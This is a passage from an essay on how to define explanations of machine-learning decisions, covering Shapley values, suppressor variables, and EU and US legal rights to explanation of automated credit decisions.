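Some researchers have tried to write a single template with blanks for the purpose and the audience. *In Terms of Explainability* compares four earlier definitions and proposes a stricter one, under which an explanation must be "provably correct" and must "measurably" help a representative of some target group to understand. A lender that adopted this definition would have to name the group (first-time borrowers, say) and the goal (deciding whether to reapply), prove from its model that the explanation is correct, and test it on people from the group. These requirements would give an auditor something specific to check, but the paper does not propose a measure of understanding. Its case study describes a traffic system that reroutes a commuter and guides an emergency driver through a junction, without measuring what either person understood.

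*Explanation Beyond Intuition* comes closer to a usable test. The person explaining a model divides it into parts, states what each part does, and gives evidence for each statement, then does the same for the way the parts combine. A model counts as inherently explainable if valid statements can cover every part and every combination. The paper applies this test to PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. Twelve statements cover its twelve inputs, four cover groups of inputs, and one covers the whole model. For example, one statement is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%, and the evidence is the model's coefficient for age.

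A model that adds up 10,000 features would probably not count as explainable. Each coefficient is easy to state, but knowing that the model sums all the features helps almost nobody understand it. This result is sensible because it explains why people call small regressions explainable but hesitate to say the same of huge ones, though both have the same mathematical form.

The test still depends on its audience, who decide what evidence is good enough. The PREDICT explanation is for academics with experience of predictive models, and even if they accepted it, that would not make it suitable for a patient. A regulator would have to choose the audience before applying the test. The test also compares the statements only with the model. The paper says that "a model can be inherently explainable but wrong", and it offers no way to check whether the model is right about heart disease.

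### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest a different way to think about the problem. A statistic reduces something complicated to a few numbers, as an average does for a list of incomes. A post-hoc explanation does the same to a model:

$$F(f,\mathcal{D},x)\in\mathbb{R}^k$$

Here *f* is the model, 𝒟 is the data distribution, *x* is the individual case, and the result is a list of *k* numbers. SHAP, LIME and the nearest counterfactual all fit this definition, but so do error rates and measures of fairness. So calling something an explanation in this sense doesn't imply that it is useful.

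On this account, a statistic is useful when it has an interpretation, which means that it formalises an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. A counterfactual has an interpretation because it answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg describe two kinds of argument that come close to proving that a formula captures an informal idea, although nobody can strictly prove this. The first is convergence. In the 1930s, several mathematicians defined "computable" in very different ways that turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured the idea. The second is derivation, in which one lists the properties that any acceptable formula must have and shows that only one formula has them all.

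Feature attribution methods do badly on convergence, since they all aim to show which features were important but often disagree. A short list of properties determines the Shapley formula, so a defender of Shapley values could appeal to derivation instead. But those properties apply only after somebody has decided how to fill in the missing features, and versions of the Shapley value disagree because they fill them in differently.

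Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect, but scientists often take it to be the probability that there is no effect. Misreadings are even more likely when nobody has said how a statistic should be interpreted.

The comparison with statistics also casts doubt on leaderboards for explanation methods. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg point out that it would be absurd to benchmark the mean against the median to see which is better. The two answer different questions about a set of incomes, and people choose between them according to what they want to know. A benchmark can measure how well an explanation method answers a question only after someone has chosen the question.

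### A feature that helps without being informative

Haufe and colleagues' main exhibit is the suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In their simplest example, the model has to predict a target *Y* from two features. *X*₂ is statistically independent of *Y*, and the other feature is

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

One could think of *X*₁ as an instrument reading that is too low by a varying amount, and of *X*₂ as a separate record of that amount. The best model adds the two and is always right, because *X*₁ + *X*₂ = *Y*. A model given only *X*₂ could do no better than guess.

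Suppose that *Y* is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that *X*₂ follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. In one case *Y* is 1 and *X*₂ is 3, so *X*₁ is −2. For a model that is a weighted sum, the version of the Shapley value that fills in missing features without regard to correlations is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where *β* is the feature's weight, *x* its value and *μ* its average. Both weights are 1 and both averages are zero, so *X*₁ gets −2 and *X*₂ gets +3. They correctly add up to the output, 1. But the only positive contribution, and the larger of the two, belongs to the feature that carries no information about *Y*.

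Suppressors probably occur often in real data. For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and an attribution would then list age among the reasons for the diagnosis.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement to rule this out, the statistical association property. If a method gives feature *j* an importance of *e*ⱼ, then

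$$e_j\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

In words, any feature with non-zero importance must have a statistical association with the target. Most popular methods lack this property. These are the results for the example:

| Method | *X*₁ | *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (gradient) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | −2 | +3 |
| SHAP, following correlations | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Rise in average squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 5 | 4 |
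| Smallest change that brings the output to zero, the borderline | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 1 | 0 |

Only the last method gives *X*₂ nothing. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a slightly more general problem, which also has two features but allows any degree of correlation between their noise. The methods that gave importance to the suppressor were:

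- gradients, integrated gradients and LIME;
- both versions of SHAP;
- counterfactual explanations;
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies;
- permutation importance and pixel flipping, which scramble or delete a feature and see how much worse the model does.

Four methods gave the suppressor no importance: Pattern, two others that average the model's output over people who share a feature value, and one form of the Shapley value that divides up the model's statistical fit instead of its output. All four account for how the features vary together in the data, although the SHAP result shows that this alone is not enough. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not help either, because Wilming and colleagues could construct cases in which the suppressor's weight was more than twice the informative feature's.

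The example is also a problem for proposals to replace post-hoc explanations with interpretable models. A sum of two features is about as simple as a model can be, and anyone can follow it. Someone who reads the weights may still wrongly conclude that *X*₂ is a sign of *Y*.

### A wrong answer, or an answer to another question

There is a good case that the methods are correct. If somebody enters 4 instead of 3 for *X*₂ and leaves *X*₁ alone, the output rises by 1, so the model does depend on *X*₂, and +3 is an accurate account of how. But if the disturbance itself grows from 3 to 4, the instrument's reading falls from −2 to −3 and the output doesn't change. The attribution is therefore wrong only if the reader takes it to describe the effect of a change in the disturbance, rather than the effect of editing the input.

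In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend Shapley values along these lines, arguing that neither way of filling in missing features is right in general. To show this, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. Using the version that ignores correlations between features reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was almost inevitable, because for such a model that version exactly equals the change in the score when a feature moves to its average. That change is still the information a refused applicant could use.

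The paper's other experiment used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the version that follows correlations found more of the 40. A biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than one particular model, so it makes sense to share credit among genes that rise and fall together.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that explanations that are "true to the model" take the model out of the setting in which people use it, and so are a poor guide to its effects on real populations. This objection is reasonable when the explanation is used to audit a hiring system, but weaker when it is given to someone who has been refused a loan, because the bank's decision depended only on the model.

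The choice that Chen and colleagues offer does not solve the suppressor problem, though. As the table shows, the version that is supposed to be true to the data gives most of the credit to *X*₂. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain why with an example about diabetes. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. Glucose in the example is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

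where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, *Y* is 1 if the patient has diabetes and *U* is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this population, 15% of patients have diabetes. If the reading is 140 after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 93%. If it is 140 after 130 grams, the probability is about 1 in 5,000, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values accordingly show carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects people from it.

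Martin and Haufe remove this effect by changing how the method treats the other features. They ask what carbohydrate would add if somebody had *set* the glucose reading to its value, rather than what it adds once we have *observed* that value. Setting the reading breaks the link between breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. The calculation requires a causal diagram of how the data came about, and observational data alone are generally not enough to recover one.

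But a doctor might ask why the model cleared a patient whose glucose was 140. The right answer is that the patient had eaten a large breakfast. A method that gives breakfast zero importance is correct about what is linked to diabetes but useless for explaining this result. It is sensible to ask both what is linked to diabetes and why the model cleared this patient, and no single number can answer both questions.

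The charge of error is therefore fair as a criticism of how people use the methods, but too strong as a claim that the methods misdescribe the model. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark in images. The model may use the watermark as a shortcut to the answer, and so fail on new images. Or it may use the watermark only to cancel unwanted variation, which can be harmless. Attributions cannot distinguish these cases, although finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons developers use them.

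An auditor faces the same ambiguity. Suppose a hiring test understates women's ability by five points, and a model adds five points to women's scores to correct for this. Sex is a suppressor here, because it is unrelated to ability but improves the prediction. An attribution would show that sex affected the result. This is the right answer if the auditor's rule forbids any use of sex, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model puts women at a disadvantage.

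People who hold this view disagree about counterfactuals. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat them as a model of a well-defined explanation, and so do Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, whereas Haufe and colleagues list them among the methods that fail. The disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. An applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, and she can learn this from a counterfactual. A doctor in intensive care wants to know what would help the patient, but a change that lowers the model's estimate of the risk may do nothing for the patient, just as treating a symptom may leave the disease untouched. The best argument I can think of for separate definitions is that the same method is right for the applicant and dangerous for the patient.

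The statistical association property also excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose that half the population has each of two gene variants, that the variants are independent, and that a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of them. Either variant alone carries no information about the disease, but together they determine it completely. Any method with the property must give both variants zero. Haufe and colleagues say that explanations might help scientists discover complex interactions between genes, but a method that met their requirement would miss this one. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, although their example, in which the target is the product of two coin flips, does not show this, because each flip is informative by itself. Wilming and colleagues also say that their analysis leaves out interactions. The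 property is therefore a good safeguard for some purposes but unsuitable as a general condition of correctness.

### Whether methods can come first

A common objection is that researchers should develop explanation methods that work before anyone demands definitions. Deep learning worked well for years before there was much theory to explain it, and explanation methods may need to develop the same way. Definitions based on today's methods might also preserve ideas that should be abandoned.

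Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see whether a new network made fewer errors, and that results on shared benchmarks improved. Explanation research has no comparable sign of progress, so they think more methods will probably add to the confusion. They are not asking researchers to stop developing methods, and by "foundations" they mean clear goals and tests that future methods could meet, more than theorems about existing methods.

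This reply seems right for most uses, but it is weaker for debugging. A developer who learns from LIME that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can remove the word, retrain the model and see whether it does better on new data. The developer can then judge the explanation by the model's accuracy, however "explanation" is defined. A refused applicant cannot do this because she cannot run the bank's model. If she follows a bad explanation, she may find out only when the bank refuses her again.

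### Whether the purposes ever run out

Another objection is that purposes can be divided indefinitely. If regulators, doctors and developers each need their own definition, then each kind of regulator and each kind of decision may need one too, and a separate standard for each would be hardly better than no standard.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, offer a way to limit the number of definitions. They sort explanations into eight categories using three distinctions: whether the information comes from the process that made the decision or from a later reconstruction, whether it covers only how the model used its inputs or also how training produced the model, and whether it concerns particular decisions or the model's behaviour in general. A household robot's owner may be content with a plausible reconstruction of why it took a longer route.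 For accident investigations and legal compliance, Sheh and Monteath want information from the decision process itself, including how training produced the model. A regulator could use these categories to say roughly what kind of explanation it wants, but they do not determine which reference profile to use or how to measure the size of a change.

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) opposes defining explanation separately for each purpose. It sorts the questions people ask into those about data, models and decisions, and argues that all of them are about causal facts. If so, explanations for different purposes would answer different questions about a single causal model.

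A precise definition can still require information that a lender may be unable to supply. Haufe and colleagues cite research on the changes a person could make to get a better decision, when those changes can affect one another. Researchers have defined the smallest such set of changes exactly, but they have also proved that finding it generally requires complete knowledge of the causal model. People rarely have that knowledge, so researchers have developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

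Separate definitions also leave open who writes them. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal test can show whether a formally defined problem matches what people wanted to know. They recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions settle this by consensus. That could succeed in a hospital, where doctors and developers both want a model that works. A bank and the applicants it rejects have less reason to agree on which question an explanation should answer, so somebody with authority over both would have to decide.

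## The view that the law already has a workable standard

Legislators have authority over both banks and applicants, and EU legislators have used it to give people a right to contest certain automated decisions and a right to information about them. On the legal view, the information has to support the right to contest, so an explanation is adequate if it enables the applicant to challenge the refusal. A court doesn't need a theory of explanation to judge whether a lender's letter did that, much as it doesn't need a theory of care to judge whether a driver took reasonable care.

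English negligence law shows how such a standard can work. In 1951 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, heard the case of a woman hit by a ball on the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far about six times in thirty years, and the judges held that the club was not negligent because the risk was so small. In 1977 the Court of Appeal considered a club whose balls flew into neighbouring gardens several times a season, and a majority found negligence. Cricket clubs then knew much more about what reasonable care required of them, even though nobody had defined "reasonable".

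The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called words like "explanation" open-textured. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles. Hart thought some of this vagueness was useful, because legislators cannot foresee every case and would decide some of them badly if they fixed a rigid definition in advance. The EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016, a year before the paper that introduced the explanation method SHAP, so a legal definition of explanation based on the methods of the time would soon have looked dated.

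General theories of explanation leave open which question an explanation should answer. A right to contest narrows the choice to what the applicant would need to know to challenge the refusal. A court's task is also easier than designing a benchmark, since the court only has to decide whether one explanation was good enough for one person.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 permits them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to ask for "meaningful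 information about the logic involved".

For years it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals guide interpretation and create no duties. Article 22 lists the binding safeguards, and explanation is not among them. Articles 13 and 14 also use the phrase about "logic" for notices that companies must give people when they obtain their data, often before making any decision. That suggests the phrase means a general description of the system, the same for everyone. The argument for a right to an explanation is that it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, 2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by an Austrian ministry, notes that official guidelines,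 national decisions and legal scholars differed on the point.

Companies also had a practical way to avoid the duty. A bank that bought a score from a credit agency could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled on the practices of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*, the Court classed the scoring itself as an automated individual decision when the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The agency then owes the person information about the logic behind the score, but the judgment did not settle what that information must contain.

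### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court addressed the content on 27 February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The appeal court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score.

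Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again. This court appointed an expert, who thought that she should receive at least:

- the personal data that the agency had processed;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
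- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

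The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice first compared the regulation's language versions. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness, the Romanian one relevance and the Spanish one importance, while the English word can refer to both intelligibility and value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information should have all these qualities. It then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

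The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot excuse itself by saying the model is too complex to explain. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. The press release isn't binding, but the requirement to explain the procedure and principles implies much the same.

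The Court of Justice also suggested in its judgment that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017. But the Court offered it only as one possibility for profiling of this kind, and did not say which changes a company should consider.

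The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person should see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may therefore never see the formula, but the authority or court can compare it with what the agency told her.

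### Applying the judgment to the loan example

The Court's standard settles several cases that the competing definitions left open. The draft ISO/IEC specification would have let a bank that relied on an applicant's postcode cite her low income instead. That explanation fails the Court's standard because the bank did not base its decision on her income.

The case of the applicant with a low income and a missed payment is more difficult. If the lender tells her only about the income, she might correct an error in that figure and still be refused. She also wouldn't know to dispute the missed payment, which might be a mistake in her file. An explanation meant to help her contest the refusal should therefore mention both. Her Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 would not be enough. They resemble Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting, which left CK unable to understand her score.

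A lender could literally follow the Court's suggestion about varying the data and still give the applicant a useless explanation. Under the "or" rule, a lender that tested one feature at a time could truthfully tell her that neither a higher income nor a clean payment record would have changed the result. This would mislead her if she concluded that the two faults did not matter. A court could reject the statement because it doesn't help her contest the decision.

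The words "actually applied" can also be hard to interpret. Software that checks an "or" rule usually stops when it finds one fault. If it checks income first, it never reads this applicant's payment record, and the lender could say that the missed payment was not used. The best reply is that the principle the lender applied was the whole rule, which it can state in one sentence. When a model's rule is too long to state, the judgment gives much less guidance about what a company may leave out.

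### The newer European duties

Credit applicants now have a more specific right. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review. The creditor's duty would remain even if an employee approved each refusal, because the directive does not require the decision to be fully automated.

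The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Article 13 covers what a system's provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capacity the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A bank might need this information to answer its customers, but Article 13 does not entitle the customers to anything.

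Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of one of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc asks how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation.

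The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date.

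Article 86's start date did not change, but hardly anyone can use it yet. The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the Chapter III duties begin, unless their designs change significantly from that date. Read literally, this exempts every Annex III system now in use, because the relevant date is 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The wording of Article 111(2) makes it hard to win an argument that a right already in force must protect somebody today.

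When people can use Article 86, they may get a fairly concrete explanation. A manual from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center provides a model letter with spaces for the input data, the weight of each criterion, the type of model, its output, the likely effects on the person, and whether the system's influence on the decision was low, medium or high. The manual suggests a one-month deadline, borrowed from the GDPR because Article 86 doesn't set one. A company could fill in such a letter without settling any philosophical dispute. However, the listed weights could fail to distinguish an "or" rule from an "and" rule, just as Shapley values do. A completed letter can also fail the manual's more important test, which is whether the person can use the explanation to exercise her rights.

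### Colorado and California

Two American states will introduce related rules on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), people who receive an adverse outcome must get a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days. They can also correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision and explain how to request more information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI, an AI company, could delay the law's start.

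A lender might try to comply by writing that an automated score contributed to the refusal. This describes the technology's role but gives the applicant little to contest. Rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027 will largely determine whether it is enough. Courts may have few chances to refine the standard, because the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a curable violation before suing them.

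California's privacy regulations are closer to the GDPR. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. A business must give any consumer who asks a plain-language account of why it used the technology, how the technology processed her information and how the business used the output in the decision.

| Law | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | How well | Starting date |
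|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company controlling the data, to a person who asks | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | Concisely and clearly enough for the person to contest the decision | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor, to a consumer who asks | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing | Clearly and comprehensibly | 20 November 2026 |
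| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to deployer | Capabilities, limits and how to interpret the output | Well enough for the deployer to use the output appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to an affected person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clearly and meaningfully | 2 August 2026, but existing systems are exempt |
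| Colorado | Deployer, to a person with an adverse outcome | The decision and the technology's role | In plain language, with details left to the attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Business, to a consumer who asks | Purpose, logic and use of the output | In plain language that shows how the technology processed her data | 1 January 2027 |

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

The main objection is that a company cannot tell from a word like "meaningful" what will comply. CK's case is good evidence for this. Faced with the same final ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, the city council thought the agency owed nothing more, while the court's expert wanted it to disclose the formula and a year of scores. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after that ruling, and it still left the Viennese court to decide exactly what the agency had to disclose.

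Other Austrian bodies disagreed about what a company must disclose. According to the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, the data protection authority's requirements included the weights, how the company determined them and a list of profile categories. The Federal Administrative Court required disclosure of the personal characteristics used and the principle of the calculation, but not the formula. A careful company could have followed the court's approach without meeting the authority's requirements.

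It is also somewhat unclear what an explanation must enable its recipient to do. The Court of Justice was mainly concerned with people contesting decisions about themselves. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the same reasoning should apply to Article 86 because both laws use the word "meaningful". BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise unlawful discrimination and breaches of the AI Act, such as inadequate human oversight. That would require much more information, since a woman could learn exactly why a lender refused her and still not know whether it treats men with similar finances differently. BEUC therefore calls for official guidelines and warns that, without them, Article 86 may become a formality.

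Defenders of the legal view can reply that open standards usually start out this uncertain and become more specific as courts and regulators decide cases. This has partly happened already. In 2018 a company could still argue that a general description of its system was enough, that its model was too complex to explain, or that national trade secret law exempted it from explaining, but the judgment in CK's case has since ruled out all three arguments.

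On 25 September 2025 the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) also decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had rejected a customer. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority found the agency's automated scoring unlawful and ordered both companies to disclose information. In a case like this, neither company can refer the customer to the other instead of disclosing information itself.

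Five days later, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. The company had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications although their credit was good, according to the authority's press release, HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that when customers asked why, the company replied with boilerplate. ADVANT Beiten's *Datenschutz Ticker Oktober 2025* (2025) notes that the authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated and was trying to improve its procedures.

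The Hamburg case shows that a regulator can punish a clear breach without an exact definition, but regulators could already do this before the Court's judgment. Enforcement Tracker records that Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023, after the bank automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history. A lender making an honest attempt to explain a complicated model cannot learn from either fine how much detail is enough. On this point, the claim that cases will supply the missing content is still mostly a prediction.

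The comparison with negligence also has a weakness, because a person hit by a cricket ball knows that something has gone wrong, whereas an applicant who receives a plausible but incomplete explanation has no particular reason to complain. CK could see the problem because the agency had sent her a good score after the operator refused her for poor credit. If courts depend on complaints, they will probably see many explanations with obvious flaws and few with subtle ones. Data protection authorities can reduce this bias by checking explanations that nobody has challenged, since Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need from a company.

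## The view that regulators should ask for something other than explanation

Some writers think a data protection authority with the power to demand whatever information it needs should usually ask for something other than an explanation. They argue that people who request explanations mostly want fair treatment, accurate decisions or a chance to correct mistakes, and that a regulator can pursue those aims more directly. It could require companies to justify their decisions, test how the decisions turn out, or allow only models simple enough to follow. These proposals call for different evidence, and a lender could satisfy any one while failing the other two.

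### Requiring a justification

An explanation can accurately describe how a decision was made without showing that the decision was right. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, that may describe the model's rule perfectly, but she still won't know whether people with her income struggle to repay or whether the lender set a sensible threshold.

An algorithm that US health systems used to allocate extra care ranked patients by their expected medical costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A complete account of how it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because those predictions were accurate. Finding the problem required asking whether cost was a good substitute for need.

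In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists will accept it only if experiments support it. Similarly, a judge doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind a decision, but the judgment has to set out the facts, the law and the argument that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on an agency's credit score.

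Górski calls technical explanations of credit decisions a "regulatory fiction", because a bank can comply formally without giving the customer anything she can use. In earlier research by Górski and a colleague, lawyers looked at texts in which LIME and similar methods had highlighted the influential passages, and were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. Górski wants banks to give customers the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument that leads to the decision.

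Górski also wants customers to be able to act on what they are told, but a justification alone may not let them. If the bank cites an applicant's low income when the model really relied on her postcode, she may find a better-paid job, apply again and get another refusal. Górski's plan for automating justifications avoids this problem only by relying on explanations, since a language model would write the justification from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods. Górski admits that the result might only seem convincing, and proposes adding logical rules that express experts' knowledge of how the system works.

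Some philosophers go further and claim that a good justification removes any need for an explanation. In one of their examples, a computer system recommends palliative care for a man with late-stage cancer, partly because of his ethnicity. Ethnicity affects the prediction only because it correlates with other things, such as how much he values meals with his community, which chemotherapy would spoil. It would help him to hear about the meals, but not to hear that his ethnicity affected the recommendation. The example is persuasive because the man and his doctor can weigh the reasons and decide for themselves. A refused loan applicant is in a weaker position, since the lender has already decided.

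Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that officials should justify a government system as a whole rather than each decision it makes. They should say why they built it to pursue one target rather than another, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. After cancelling A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the UK government used an algorithm to estimate grades from students' rankings within their schools and each school's past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A student could have learned exactly how the algorithm used her school's record without learning whether that use was justified. According to Pamuk, the public could hold officials to account because the government disclosed which schools had lost out and how its aim of limiting grade inflation had led to this. The algorithm was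 legal, but the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned.

### Testing the results

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as making sure that a system does not discriminate. An investigator who suspects a lender of discriminating against women can compare how often it refuses men and women with similar finances, without needing an explanation of any single refusal.

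Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Suppose a lender rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. She may reasonably ask why loan history matters. A long history could be evidence that people use credit responsibly, or it could merely be more common among the well-off, in which case requiring it may entrench inequality. To answer her, someone has to give a reason, and a model doesn't have reasons. Taylor adds that in a complex model it may be impossible even to identify which factors affected the decision. A general right to explanation would also expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced.

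Some of these obstacles are smaller for a regulator than for the public. Anyone who can run the lender's model can change the loan history and see whether the decision changes. The model has no reasons, but the lender's staff presumably had some for including loan history, and a regulator can order them to state those reasons or admit they had none.

The case for judging by results is stronger in medicine, where doctors already follow many well-tested recommendations that nobody can explain well. Even there, a trial shows only how a system performed under that trial's conditions. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that they will work elsewhere. A model that relied on a peculiarity of one hospital's scanners could pass every test there and fail at another hospital.

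Lending is harder to test. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so, so it cannot directly count the good customers it turned away. An individual also learns very little from average results. If a lender wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, an applicant it has just refused cannot tell from that figure whether she is one of them. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the aims behind the demand for explanations.

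### Allowing only models that people can follow

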